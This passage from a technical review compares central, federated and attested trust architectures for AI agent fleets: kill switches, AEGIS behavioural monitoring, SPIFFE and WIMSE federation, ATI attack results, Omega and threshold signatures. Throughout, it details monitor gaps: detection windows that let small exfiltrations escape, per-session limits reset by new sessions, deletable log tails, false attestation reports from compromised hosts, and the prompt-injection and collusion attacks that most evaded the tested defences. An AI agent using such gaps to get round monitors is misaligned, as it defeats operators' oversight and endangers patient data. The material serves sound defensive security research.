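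Refusing new tokens may also leave an agent working until its current token expires. A gateway can act sooner by cutting off the agent's traffic. Brittany Doncaster, chief architect at Delta Air Lines, described such a switch at AWS's re:Invent conference. According to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026), Delta designed it to block traffic to an agent within seconds if the agent's evaluation scores cross a threshold. Head Topics' *AWS 재인벤트 2026, 델타항공과 콕스 오토모티브 AI 안전 시스템 공개* (2026) adds that a smaller drop in the scores triggers a warning first, and that the switch can cut off one agent or the whole fleet. Because this is Delta's own account, given at a vendor's conference, it is better evidence of what the airline wanted than of how well the switch works. Both kinds of stop also need a running control plane.

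### One audit record

After an incident, an investigator has to work out which agent did what, and on whose authority. If every host keeps its own log, the investigator first has to collect the logs and reconcile their formats and clocks. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says the service will instead log all enforcement decisions in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring system, where security and compliance teams can audit them.

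A record of decisions is more useful alongside a list of the agents that ought to exist. In August 2026, AWS released a registry that catalogues an organisation's agents and tools, with an approval workflow and an audit trail (AWS, 2026). It automatically detects agents on AgentCore across all the organisation's accounts. This partly solves the problem Dunlap described, of companies that cannot see which agents they have. But staff have to add agents that run elsewhere, so an agent on a forgotten server may never appear.

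Microsoft's identity protection service also uses central records, from which it detects six types of risk, including access to unfamiliar resources and sudden increases in logins. An administrator can mark a suspicious agent as compromised, which sets its risk level to high, and Microsoft supplies a policy template that blocks high-risk agents from logging in.

"One record" is often several logs with one owner. Microsoft acknowledges that the activity logs for Graph, its programming interface, do not separate agents from other applications and users, so an investigator has to combine them with the login records to identify which activity came from agents. Combining one company's logs is still much easier than obtaining logs from three companies.

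### A small base to defend

Security engineers also favour central control because it leaves fewer things to protect. The hospital can keep one signing key in dedicated hardware, restrict it to two administrators and patch one service promptly. If 30 hosts could each approve requests, the hospital would have to protect every one of them as carefully. If each host had, for illustration, an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance of at least one being compromised that year would be about 26%.

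That comparison overstates the advantage of centralising because it leaves out how many hosts each break-in affects. If each of the 30 authorities can approve requests only for its own host, the hospital can expect to lose control of 30 × 0.01 = 0.3 hosts a year. A central service with the same 1% risk would expose all 30 hosts in a single break-in, so the expected loss is also 0.01 × 30 = 0.3. Centralising reduces the expected loss only if the hospital defends the central service better than it would have defended the individual hosts. This seems likely for a hospital with a small security team, though it would still lose control of all 30 hosts at once if the central service were broken into.

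Entra has a similar concentration within each kind of agent. According to Guardz's *The Anatomy of Entra Agent ID*, the blueprint holds the credentials that authenticate every agent created from it. The hospital therefore has fewer credentials to guard, but each matters more because it can authenticate many agents.

### Patterns that no single host can see

Suppose one hospital agent copies 40 patient records into a shared folder, and another agent sends them to an outside service. The first is allowed to write to the folder, and the second is allowed to read it and contact the service, so a host that sees only one of these events has little reason to flag it. A central authority that sees both can connect them.

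The AgentCore policy service does only part of this. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that depend on earlier events, such as permitting a sale of shares only if a matching approval came within the previous hour. But each rule can use the history of only one session, and the calling program chooses the session's identifier. An agent limited to ten calls per session gets another ten by starting a new session. The rules also can't connect two agents that work in separate sessions, or control requests that cross between AWS accounts or regions. The policy service is well placed to detect patterns across agents and sessions, but AWS doesn't yet offer customers rules that do so. InfoQ (2026) reports that AWS plans to add policies for handoffs between agents to Dogwood, the language of these rules.

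### AEGIS, a central verifier that watches behaviour

AEGIS, a system presented in *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026), does make the connection. It monitors agents on high-performance computing clusters, where many users share machines and file storage, and a scheduler (here, Slurm) decides which jobs run where. Li and colleagues worry about hijacked authorised agents, which hold valid credentials but follow an attacker's instructions after a prompt injection. The cluster has to allow an agent's encrypted traffic to the language model, so a hijacked agent can hide stolen data in that traffic.

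They call their method behavioural attestation. Its evidence mainly describes what the agent has been doing, whereas the evidence in ordinary remote attestation describes the software that a host started.

1. A user, a template or a language model that reads the task description specifies which files, network addresses and tools the agent may use, and how much data it may send. AEGIS signs this profile and ties it to the agent's job number.
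2. A collector on each machine records the agent's requests to the operating system to open, read and write files, make connections, send data and start programs. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel.
3. Every second, the collector signs a bundle of this evidence and sends it to a central verifier.
4. The verifier compares the bundle with the profile. It also keeps a graph of file and network activity across the cluster, and raises an alert if one agent reads from a location where another has recently written.
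5. Depending on the severity of a violation, AEGIS slows the agent down, cuts off its access to shared files, has Slurm suspend the job, or ends the job and revokes its credentials.

Li and colleagues tested four attacks on one machine with 256 processor cores. In the first three, the attacker hid instructions in shared data, left them in a temporary folder shared by different users' jobs, or put them in the output of a compromised tool. In the fourth, two agents cooperated to move data out. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, with a median delay of about 500 milliseconds, and the verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's time.

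The delay reflects the timing of the test more than the speed of the analysis. Each attack began halfway through a one-second reporting window, so detection took half a second. With ten-second windows, it took five seconds. An attack that began just after a report would take almost the whole window to detect, and containment would take longer still.

AEGIS is better suited to cutting short a large theft than to preventing a small one, because an agent can steal a small amount of data in the half second before detection. In three of the four attacks in these trials, between 50 and 519 bytes escaped before detection, exactly matching the amounts in separate simulations where the theft succeeded. The attackers had therefore probably finished sending their small test payloads before the alarm. At one gigabit per second, an agent could send about 60 megabytes in half a second, enough for a great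 many patient records in text form.

The low processor figure also leaves out the overhead of collecting the evidence. In tests that only repeated one type of request, monitoring made opening files 24% slower and reading them 28% slower. Li and colleagues treat these as upper limits, since real jobs also do other work. In simulations with a mixed workload, total overhead rose from 1.1% with 10 agents to 4.0% with 500.

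### How much the central view contributed

A controlled test program replayed the same four attacks against AEGIS and other defences. AEGIS caught all four. A filter for outgoing data, a file-access monitor and a strict sandbox each caught two, and analytics that judged each agent separately caught none.

Per-agent analytics caught none of the four attacks, but that is only limited evidence for a central view. Three of the attacks involved only one hijacked agent, so the analytics did not miss them by failing to connect several agents. AEGIS caught those three by comparing the agent's actions with its profile or with known attack patterns, and a better per-agent monitor might have done the same.

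A more informative test removed parts of AEGIS one at a time. Without correlation between agents, detection fell from 100% to 75% because AEGIS missed the coordinated attack. But removing any one of the volume limits, sensitive-file detection or the list of known injection patterns also reduced detection to 75%. Each of the four mechanisms accounted for exactly one attack, and only correlation needs evidence about more than one agent. AEGIS ships with the injection list switched off, so by default it would have caught three of the four attacks.

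Li and colleagues conclude that the coordinated attack is visible only when the verifier compares agents. But in their test on a real machine, the attack also broke a rule about forbidden files, which a collector could have checked by itself. The test also used only one machine, so the verifier never had to connect events on different hosts. The experiment supports comparing agents, but it doesn't show that a central service has to do it.

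The evidence about false alarms is also thin. AEGIS raised none during 42 harmless actions across six simulated workflows, and Li and colleagues do not claim that false alarms are impossible. Even if those actions were a random sample of real work, the true rate could be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a fleet that performs 10,000 actions a day would produce about 700 false alarms, and some might suspend legitimate jobs.

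AEGIS also assumes that the kernel and the collector on each machine are trustworthy, and that nobody has compromised the scheduler's control plane. An intruder who controls the kernel can feed the collector false information, which the collector will then sign. Remote attestation could narrow this gap, but it would show only that the host started with the approved kernel and collector. A profile that permits too much creates a different gap, because actions within the profile don't count as violations. Li and colleagues want a person to review profiles where security matters most.

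Cluster size also limits a central verifier. A cluster of 1,000 machines would send it 1,000 signed bundles every second, and it would have to keep one graph of all their activity. Li and colleagues say their central verifier is not yet the final design for systems with thousands of machines, and suggest distributing some of the aggregation.

### How far one authority can reach

A large company may struggle to bring even its own agents under one authority. *Govern natively, federate outward, and what breaks across trust domains*, by the AI software company DataRobot, describes a typical company with one directory for employees, others for software in different departments, and three more from acquisitions. DataRobot considers it hopeless to replace them all with one system. It recommends governing agents from one control plane that accepts identities from the existing directories, which would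 centralize the rules but not the identities.

A central service can also cover agents outside its vendor's cloud. Microsoft publishes instructions for giving Entra identities to agents that run on AWS or Google Cloud. The organisation still owns those agents and can decide to register them.

Central control is harder when an agent belongs to another organisation. DataRobot argues that products such as Entra Agent ID and AgentCore work because one platform issues the identity and can monitor every step, and that neither has authority over another organisation's systems. Li and colleagues likewise recommend AEGIS for sites that control both how jobs start and how they stop. One such verifier could cover the hospital, the insurer and the billing company only if all three sent it a record of every file their agents open and let it shut down jobs on their machines.

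## The case for trust federated across hosts and organisations

The hospital, the insurer and the billing company are unlikely to give one outside verifier that much power over their machines. With federated trust they give up less control, because each organisation keeps governing its own agents. A supporter of federation can accept central control inside the hospital and still reject an authority above the hospital.

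### What each organisation keeps

If the contractor's CA signs every certificate in the fleet, the hospital depends on an outsider's security even for traffic that never leaves the building. In a federation, the hospital signs its own agents' certificates and accepts the billing company's key only for billing agents. The two organisations exchange only public keys, so neither has to accept the other's master key, and they need no common root.

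Separate authorities also limit how far a breach spreads. Suppose each CA has an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a given year. A breach of the contractor's CA would expose all 300 agents. If the three organisations run their own CAs, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 3%, but the chance that all three are is one in a million. As in the comparison of 30 hosts with one central service, the expected number of exposed agents is the same either way, but federation makes breaches more frequent and smaller. That is better if damage grows faster than the number of agents exposed. It probably would here, because the hospital could cut off a compromised billing company and keep treating patients. Federation helps less if all three run the same CA software, since one flaw could then expose all of them.

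A federation also lets each member apply its own law to its own data, although the member may still have to reconcile that law with a partner's conditions. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) argues that the European Union, the United States and China are developing incompatible rules for AI. A single rulebook for members in all three would have to satisfy every regime.

The hospital likewise keeps its own log of who read which record, so no contractor holds the log and no partner can edit it. After an incident, however, an investigator has to combine several logs. According to the survey *AI Identity* (2026), no single standard for exchanging audit records between organisations has been broadly adopted.

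### Trust domains and key bundles

Engineers can already federate identities for ordinary software with SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard that gives running programs cryptographic identities. Kurtz and Krawiecka recommend it for AI agents in companies. SPIFFE's basic unit is the trust domain, and each domain has its own issuing authority and names. A domain's bundle is the set of public keys that others need to check its credentials.

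Under the SPIFFE federation specification, the hospital would come to recognise billing agents as follows.

1. The billing company publishes its bundle at a fixed web address, the bundle endpoint.
2. A hospital administrator enters that address, the method for authenticating it, and the name of the billing company's trust domain.
3. The hospital's control plane downloads the bundle, stores it under that name and passes it to the hospital's services. It then checks for changes regularly, every five minutes unless the bundle specifies another interval.
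4. When billing agent 17 presents a credential, the hospital's service checks it against the billing company's bundle and no other.

The relationship runs in one direction, so the billing company needs a second one before it can recognise hospital agents. The hospital can end the relationship without anyone's permission by deleting its copy of the bundle, no longer checking the endpoint and making sure that its services drop their copies.

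The billing company should publish a new key three to five checking intervals before using it, or 15 to 25 minutes at the default rate, so that a partner that misses a check or two still receives the key in time. Because the hospital uses a stored copy of the keys, it can recognise billing agents even when the billing company's endpoint is offline, but it may also go on accepting a key that the company has since withdrawn.

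SPIFFE forbids members to merge the bundles they collect. Suppose the hospital put the insurer's and the billing company's keys into one pool and accepted any credential that any key in the pool could verify. The insurer's CA could then sign a certificate for "billing agent 17", and the hospital would accept it. Web browsers work roughly this way, with one store of trusted roots for all sites. SPIFFE instead ties each bundle to one domain's names, and certificate systems can do the same with a name constraint, a rule that limits which names a CA may certify.

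A federation can be weaker than a central authority if it doesn't use name constraints to limit each member's CA to that member's own agents. If eight members' CAs each have an independent 1% chance of compromise, the chance that at least one is compromised is 7.7%. If the members pool their keys, that one breach lets the attacker impersonate any agent in the federation. With name constraints, the chance that an attacker can forge a given member's agents is 1%, the same as with one central CA that has a 1% chance of compromise.

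The limit depends on correct configuration. In one of the specification's examples, a customer called Alice publishes her bundle on a page at her web host, which has its own trust domain. If a partner's software guesses the trust domain's name from the web address, it records Alice's keys as the host's, and Alice can impersonate the host. The administrator therefore has to enter the name explicitly. An attacker who can alter these settings can bypass the cryptography.

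Federation members with no common root may still depend on public certificate authorities (CAs). SPIFFE offers two ways to authenticate a bundle endpoint. In the easier one, the endpoint uses an ordinary website certificate from a public CA. The CA doesn't sign any agent's credential, but an attacker who obtains a false certificate for the billing company's address and can intercept the hospital's connection could supply false keys. In the other, the endpoint authenticates itself with a SPIFFE credential, so the hospital must first get a copy of the right bundle from somewhere else. Email is too easy to forge for this purpose, according to SPIFFE. One domain can also serve another's bundle, but SPIFFE discourages long chains because a compromise at one link compromises the next.

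Agent developers have begun to use the method. AGNTCY's *Federation Bundle Profiles* describes both ways of exchanging bundles between members of its Directory, a federated listing of agents. Setup could become a burden in a large federation. If every member recognises every other, three organisations need six one-way relationships, eight need 56, and 100 need 9,900. Few organisations would deal with all the others, so a real federation would probably need far fewer relationships.

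The same mechanism can separate systems within a single organisation. SPIFFE's first use case is a company that separates testing from live systems, or payment-card systems from the rest. The hospital could put the agents that read psychiatric notes into their own trust domain, so that someone who stole a key from the appointments domain could not forge their identities. If the same administrators ran both domains, the protection would be weaker than it is between companies.

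### The IETF's work on workload identity

SPIFFE lets the hospital establish who is calling, but it doesn't specify how a request carries a person's authority through several agents. The IETF working group WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) is writing standards for this. A workload is software that runs for a specific purpose, such as an agent. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) uses trust domains much as SPIFFE does. Two names that differ only in their trust domain refer to different workloads. The group's main credentials are bound to a private key, so a thief who copies a credential from a log cannot use it without the key.

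To make a call across domains, the billing agent first authenticates to the billing company's token service, which determines what the agent may show to outsiders and issues a token for the call. The agent exchanges this token at the hospital's token service for an access token, which it sends with its request. Each organisation can therefore apply its own policy at its token service, and the hospital doesn't need to understand the billing company's internal credentials.

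Salowey and colleagues treat an AI agent as a workload with delegated authority. A billing agent acting for a clerk, for example, inherits the clerk's authority and must stay within it. Each time it calls another agent, it must state what that agent may do, or the last agent in a long chain could have more authority than the clerk had. When an agent acts without instructions from any person or service, it must make this visible, for example by using a separate identity.

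The architecture also lets a gateway at the boundary replace the name of an internal workload with the name of the whole service. This hides the billing company's internal layout from outsiders, but the hospital's log could then show only "billing service" when an investigator would want to know it was "billing agent 17". Partners may therefore have to agree on how much detail to reveal.

The IETF's workload identity standards were still unfinished in September 2026. In June, the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)* listed seven working-group drafts and no published standard. According to the IETF minutes of the July meeting, the draft on credentials was in last call, the final round of comments within the group, and its editors hoped to finish before the next meeting, in San Francisco. The IETF's mailing list (2026) shows that a draft on signing web requests was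 in last call by early September. The architecture draft needed more reviews, and the section on crossing trust boundaries in its July version still contained a note to align it with other IETF work.

When a credential arrives from an unfamiliar domain, the hospital has no standard way to find that domain's keys. IETF's *WIMSE Trust Domain Discovery* (2026) proposes one, but it would establish only that the keys belong to the domain's name. The hospital would still have to decide whether to trust the organisation behind it. At the July meeting, most speakers supported adopting a draft on authenticating AI agents, and the chair planned to ask the group whether to adopt it.

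Organisations can federate identities with SPIFFE today, but the WIMSE working group has not yet agreed on how one organisation's agent should prove to another organisation what software it runs. A proposal to carry attestation evidence in web request headers met two objections in July. One participant cited a known vulnerability and wanted the evidence tied to the session. This recalls the relay attack, in which an altered host forwards a healthy host's report. Another participant thought that combining evidence about a platform with evidence about a key would be very complex.

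### Why each organisation might run its own verifier

Even a federation with separate CAs can become centralised if it sends all its attestation evidence to one verifier. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, objects to a similar concentration of power in a single agent that plans, carries out and evaluates its own actions, which Ruan calls a "Logic Monopoly". Ruan would divide setting the rules, doing the work and judging the results among three independent branches. Similar reasoning counts against having one verifier judge every member's hosts.

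Ruan's own remedy calls for some caution, because it comes from a working paper without peer review, published by a foundation that proposes its own blockchain to record every agent's identity and contracts. Many parties might run the blockchain, but every member would depend on one ledger and one set of rules, so the proposal is closer to a divided central authority than to a federation.

It would be simpler for each organisation to run its own verifier, but the hospital would then have to interpret evidence from whatever hardware its partners use. *TrustMee* (2026) describes a way to reduce that work. The hardware's vendor, or another trusted project, writes and signs a small program that checks evidence from its platform. The billing company's host sends this program, or a reference to it, along with the evidence. The hospital's verifier measures the program, runs it in a sandbox and applies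 the hospital's own policy to the output.

The host can supply the program that checks it because the developer signs that program, and an altered host cannot produce the developer's signature for an altered version. The hospital still has to decide which developers to accept, but it no longer has to build each vendor's checks into its verifier.

Partners with different hardware may also want to check each other directly. *AI Identity* describes CrossGuard, a protocol that lets machines with Intel's and AMD's shielded processors attest to each other without shared trust infrastructure. But CrossGuard keeps attestation records on a blockchain, which seems to be another kind of shared infrastructure. Although members can decentralise the checking, *Enhancing the Security of Rollup Sequencers using Decentrally Attested TEEs* (2025) acknowledges that they cannot decentralise Intel's own certification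 service.

### Agent Trust Infrastructure in the hospital example

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) combines these ideas in one design for agents and tests it against attacks. Each organisation runs its own CA, called an AgentCA, and partners exchange the public keys of these CAs, with no root above them. The checks run in a reference monitor, a checkpoint outside the language model, so an attacker cannot bypass them by manipulating the model. In this design, the billing agent's request for a patient's record would pass through five layers, called planes.

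1. **Identity.** The billing agent signs the request with its private key. Its identifier is the SHA-256 hash of its public key, so it cannot choose another agent's identifier.
2. **Trust.** The hospital's monitor checks that the certificate matches this identifier, has not expired, and carries the signature of a CA in the federation. A name constraint requires that CA to belong to the organisation named in the certificate. The monitor also checks that the hospital has not revoked the agent or the billing company.
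3. **Attestation.** The monitor compares the hospital agent's model, its tools and a hash of its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) with approved versions. This check concerns the agent that is about to answer.
4. **Policy.** The monitor checks each tool call the hospital agent makes. A request from another organisation may read data but not write it, nobody may process the same transaction twice, and a sensitive office releases only one record per read.
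5. **Accountability.** The hospital's log records the agent that made the request, the model that acted, the time, the tool and a hash of the tool's arguments. Each entry is signed and includes the hash of the previous entry.

The monitor allows an ordinary request for one record. If a hidden instruction leads the billing agent to request a change to the patient's diagnosis code, the monitor blocks the hospital agent's attempt to write it. But the rules don't check the reason for a request, so a hijacked billing agent could request and receive another patient's record unless the hospital had added narrower permissions of its own.

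Anyone checking the log can detect a changed entry because the hashes no longer match, but can't tell whether the latest entries have been removed, because nothing records how long the log should be. Nguyen and Husain suggest independent witnesses as one remedy, and the partners in a federation could fill that role. If the hospital sent the billing company the latest hash every hour, the company could detect the removal of any entry made up to the last hash it received.

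### What the attacks found

Nguyen and Husain simulated the offices of eight universities, with five agents in each organisation. They wrote 14 attacks and ran each one three times in five wordings on five language models, making 75 trials per attack. Five judge models voted on whether the system had contained the attack. The researchers started with no defence, then added one at a time the four planes that can block a request.

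| Attack | Contained with no defence | Contained with all planes | Plane meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without credentials | 20% | 100% | Identity |
| Stolen or forged certificate | 53% | 100% | Trust |
| Compromised partner organisation | 37% | 100% | Trust |
| Expired certificate | 54% | 100% | Trust |
| CA certifies another organisation's agent | 75% | 100% | Trust |
| Model replacement | 0% | 100% | Attestation |
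| Altered tool | 79% | 100% | Attestation |
| Altered system prompt | 27% | 100% | Attestation |
| Replayed transaction | 15% | 75% | Policy |
| Unauthorised write to a partner's records | 15% | 71% | Policy |
| Bulk export by an insider | 96% | 81% | Policy, in part |
| Compromised agent | 44% | 67% | None |
| Prompt injection | 51% | 52% | None |
| Collusion | 31% | 32% | None, but the log flags it |

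With the defences, average containment rose from 43% to 84%. For the attacks with an expired certificate, a misused CA and an altered prompt, Nguyen and Husain ran only the baseline and the step that should stop the attack, and inferred the other values. The 11 attacks they ran in every configuration give a more direct comparison, and on those containment rose from 40% to 80%. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often with the defences (92%) as without them (91%).

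The benefit of attestation is clearest when an attacker replaces the model. The attacker ran an agent on GPT-3.5-Turbo instead of the approved model. The substitute did its job normally under a valid key and certificate, so neither the model's own caution nor an identity check could reveal the swap. Comparing the running model with the approved one caught the swap every time.

Changes of 10 to 25 percentage points also occurred in cases that no plane targets, so Nguyen and Husain treat changes of that size as noise. The apparent improvement against a compromised agent and the apparent decline against bulk export are therefore not evidence that the planes had an effect. The policy rules fell short of 100% because each applies only to a particular call. The rule against replays, for example, checks for a transaction number, which some models left out.

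The averages depend heavily on the choice of attacks. A check at the entrance can recognise eight of the 14 attacks, and containment reaches 100% for all eight. For the three that no blocking plane addresses, containment averages only about 50% with all planes on. Prompt injection is one of these, because the malicious text reaches a legitimate agent through data the agent has permission to read. Collusion, in which one request combines private data from two offices, looks the same as honest work that needs data from both. A hospital worried mainly about prompt injection would gain much less than the headline figure suggests.

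### How much of this is evidence for federation

Nguyen and Husain compared their defences only with no defence, so their results don't show that federation is safer than a central authority running the same checks. Most of the checks would work equally well under one authority, since a central gateway can also refuse an unsigned request, compare a model with an approved one or block a write. In the attack most specific to federation, a CA certifies another organisation's agent. A fleet with only one CA has no second CA to misuse, so the name constraint fixed a weakness that federation itself had introduced.

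The simulation was also much more centralised than the design. All eight organisations ran in one process, with one monitor and one shared log. The attack runs used only two organisations, and most attacks took place inside one of them. The monitor checked a caller's key and certificate once, where the request entered the federation. When the request moved from one organisation to the other, the only check on entry was whether the partner had been revoked.

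The single monitor made the policy rules easier to enforce because it observed every call and could always identify where a request had started. Suppose the insurer asks the billing company to ask the hospital for a record. In a federation, the hospital's own monitor would receive a request from the billing company, and could detect the insurer's part only from signed delegation tokens sent with the request. Nguyen and Husain left such tokens out because a single monitor did not need them. Their results on unauthorised writes therefore depend on a view across organisations that a real federation would have to reconstruct.

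The attestation checks compared values inside the same process, and no host sent a signed report to another. A result of 100% shows that the comparison ran at the right moment and that refusals took effect. It offers no evidence about nonces, relayed reports or stale reference values, which are the harder parts of attestation between hosts.

The same caution applies to speed. The checks took about 174 microseconds per request on one laptop, of which 151 microseconds went to identity and trust and 0.2 to attestation. Nguyen and Husain are right that this is tiny compared with a call to a language model, which can take seconds. But the figure includes no network traffic or hardware attestation, and the attestation time excludes hashing the system prompt. They also did not measure the system under heavy load.

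The agent models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are old or small by the standards of late 2026. This hardly affects the results for forged certificates, because the monitor rejects such certificates before any model runs. But the choice of model matters a great deal for prompt injection. Two of the models never resisted it and another resisted it 93% of the time, so current models could give quite different figures. The scoring also has weaknesses. Four of the five judges were among the models tested, and some early trials may have counted an empty reply as a real one. The judges agreed on 96% of their votes, so no single biased judge is likely to have changed much.

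Nguyen and Husain have also released a software package that comes closer to attestation between organisations. It lets the billing company's CA write the agent's approved model, tools and prompt hash into its identity token, using WIMSE's token formats. If the token contains this record, each request must carry a signed Entity Attestation Token that lists what the agent is running now. The hospital compares the two before its own agent sees the request. Nguyen and Husain examined other open-source tools and found none that lets the receiving organisation check the caller this way. The containment figures come from the simulation, not this package.

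Under this arrangement, the billing company approves the configuration and its host reports on it. The hospital can detect a swapped model if the host still reports accurately. But an intruder who controls the host can run any model and report the approved one, and the package cannot detect the false report. Nguyen and Husain propose hardware-backed attestation to close this gap but have not built it.

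## The case for a central authority that is checked or divided

An organisation can set one policy for its whole fleet and still limit how much anyone has to trust the authority that applies it. The authority can use hardware-backed attestation, which Nguyen and Husain proposed but did not build, to prove what software it runs. Alternatively, several parties can share its signing power so that none can sign alone. Attestation exposes an attacker who replaces the authority's software, while shared signing power also protects against one who steals a key or bribes an administrator without changing the software.

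### An orchestrator that proves what it runs

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that runs many agents under one attested orchestrator. The orchestrator is infrastructure that starts agents, carries their messages and checks their actions against a policy.

Omega is designed to protect agents from the cloud operator without giving each one its own confidential virtual machine. In its designers' tests, booting one such machine took about 18 seconds on AMD's SEV-SNP hardware, which allows only about 500 of them per server. A fleet of 10,000 agents would therefore need at least 20 servers. In a simulated fleet of that size on 64 servers, with one machine per agent, the slowest 1% of requests waited at least 38 seconds before their agent could run, about 22 times as long as with ordinary containers. Omega instead puts its agents in one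 confidential virtual machine, where starting another agent takes about a tenth of a second.

Agents that share a machine could attack one another or the orchestrator. Omega separates them with privilege levels, a feature of SEV-SNP that stops code from accessing the memory of more privileged levels. A small trusted monitor runs at the most privileged level and controls access to memory, and the orchestrator runs one level below it. The agents and the language model run at the lowest level, each in its own address space. An agent has no direct access to the network or the disk, so all its tool calls and messages go through the orchestrator.

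The agent's provider writes the policy as a template, and the user fills in the values, such as which servers the agent may contact or how often it may call a tool. The hospital could let an appointment agent call only the calendar.

### Measuring only what has changed

Attesting the whole system for every request would be slow because hashing the language model alone takes many seconds. Omega's differential attestation measures the stable parts once and reuses the results.

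1. The processor measures the trusted monitor before the virtual machine starts. As the machine boots, a software version of a TPM records the measurements of the firmware and the platform's kernel, and the boot continues only if they match the approved values.
2. The platform checks the GPU's attestation report.
3. The user sends a nonce. The platform generates a key pair for an encrypted channel and gets a signed report from the processor that contains the nonce, the hash of the GPU's report and the hash of the public key. The user checks the report and opens the channel. Each user does this only once.
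4. When a user first calls an agent, Omega fetches its code, model and policy from a registry, measures each of them and stores the measurements in protected memory.
5. After every request, Omega measures only the input, the user's policy and the result. It combines these with the stored measurements and a new nonce, and returns the report along with the result.

Bodea and colleagues found that attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model, 1.6 for the agent and about 0.2 for the input and output. Repeating all of it for each of 100 requests to one agent would take about 43 minutes. Differential attestation takes about 45 seconds for all 100, including 25.5 seconds for the platform, model and agent, which it measures only once.

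The final report covers the policy as well as the software. If the contractor's orchestrator worked this way, the hospital could check which rules the orchestrator had applied to a request, though it would still have to judge whether the rules were sensible. A stored measurement can also be out of date. Bodea and colleagues assume a component keeps behaving as measured and do not try to defend against its later compromise.

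They also modelled the protocol in Tamarin, the tool that exposed the unwritten assumptions in SANA. They proved that if a user accepts the final report, a genuine Omega system computed the result for that request with the required software, and no attacker learned the request or the result. The proof assumes that attestation of the processor and GPU works correctly and that Omega has a secure channel to the registry.

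### What the tests of Omega covered

The prototype did not include the privilege levels, and Bodea and colleagues ran the evaluation without the trusted boot. The experiments therefore measure Omega's speed and policy checks but do not test whether a hostile agent could break into the orchestrator. Bodea and colleagues estimate that isolation would add at most 0.03% to the running time, based on a separate measurement of the switching time between levels.

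On WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks such as tracking an order, Omega took 5% to 20% less time per step than a design with one confidential virtual machine per agent. It took 36% longer on average than ordinary containers, which don't protect agents from the cloud operator. It also used about a tenth of the memory of the one-machine-per-agent design.

To test the policy checks, the researchers planted malicious instructions in the agent's context. The attacks tried to steal data, repeat a purchase, read forbidden files, use privileged tools or change the amount of a payment. Between 90% and 100% succeeded without a policy, and none succeeded with one. However, the researchers wrote a policy to block each attack they were about to run, so the test shows that the orchestrator enforces a suitable rule, but not how often an operator would have written that rule in advance. Blocking the altered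 payment also depends on a person noticing the wrong amount and refusing to confirm it.

Blocking an attack did not fully restore the agent's performance. The best of three models made the correct tool call in 99% of tasks without an attack, 71% with an attack and no policy, and 81% with an attack and a policy.

Omega does not defend against physical attacks, side channels (leaks through timing and similar traces) or denial of service. Denial of service matters most for a fleet, because the cloud operator can switch off the virtual machine and stop every agent inside it at once. An authority that proves its software is trustworthy can still be a single point of failure.

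*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) calls Omega one of the more complete systems of its kind, but finds that it doesn't fully solve the problems of stale evidence and of tracing results through long chains of delegation. The paper also warns that an operator can often return a confidential virtual machine to an older snapshot. If the hospital revoked an agent at noon, a machine restored from an 11:00 snapshot might accept that agent again. Omega can detect old entries in its stored logs because it numbers them with a counter that the operator cannot turn back. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the supervisor in a separate attested virtual machine from the agents and keeps its log in an outside ledger, so earlier records survive even if an attacker later takes over the supervisor.

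### One signing key in several hands

The contractor's administrator, or anyone who steals the administrator's password, might misuse an authority without changing its software. A two-of-three quorum prevents this, but software designed for one signature will not accept two. *RFC 9591* and similar specifications instead describe threshold signatures, in which the parties jointly produce one signature. NIST (2025) describes the general idea as dividing a private key into secret shares and carrying out the operation jointly.

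Suppose the hospital, the insurer and the billing company are parties 1, 2 and 3. The private key is a number *s*, and party *i* holds the share

*f*(*i*) = *s* + *a* × *i* (mod *q*)

Here *a* is a random number that nobody keeps, *q* is a large prime, and "mod *q*" means the remainder after division by *q*. The shares are points on a line. A single share reveals nothing about the key, because one point is consistent with every possible value of *s*. Two points determine the line, so the hospital's and the insurer's shares, for example, give *s* = 2*f*(1) − *f*(2).

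With the toy values *q* = 11, *s* = 5 and *a* = 3, the shares are 8, 0 and 3. The hospital and the insurer would compute 2 × 8 − 0 = 16, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 11.

If they actually computed *s*, whichever machine did so could steal it. They can avoid this with the kind of signature that SANA uses, in which the signature on a message *M* is H(*M*)^*s*. The hospital computes H(*M*)^*f*(1) and the insurer computes H(*M*)^*f*(2). Anyone can then combine the two:

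(H(*M*)^*f*(1))² / H(*M*)^*f*(2) = H(*M*)^(2*f*(1) − *f*(2)) = H(*M*)^*s*

The result is an ordinary signature under one public key, and no machine ever held *s* while making it. The parties must also generate the key jointly, because a dealer who created the shares would know *s*.

*RFC 9591*, by Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, specifies FROST, a method for Schnorr signatures, another widely used family. FROST gives up some resistance to sabotage for efficiency. *Scalable Multi-domain Trust Infrastructures for Segmented Networks* (2023) explains that the honest parties can identify a signer who misbehaves, but the attempt to sign fails. Under a two-of-three rule, the other two parties can start again unless one of them is offline.

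NIST has not yet settled on standard threshold schemes. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invites public submissions, and NIST scheduled 24 preview talks between 30 September and 13 October 2026.

### One joint signature or several separate ones

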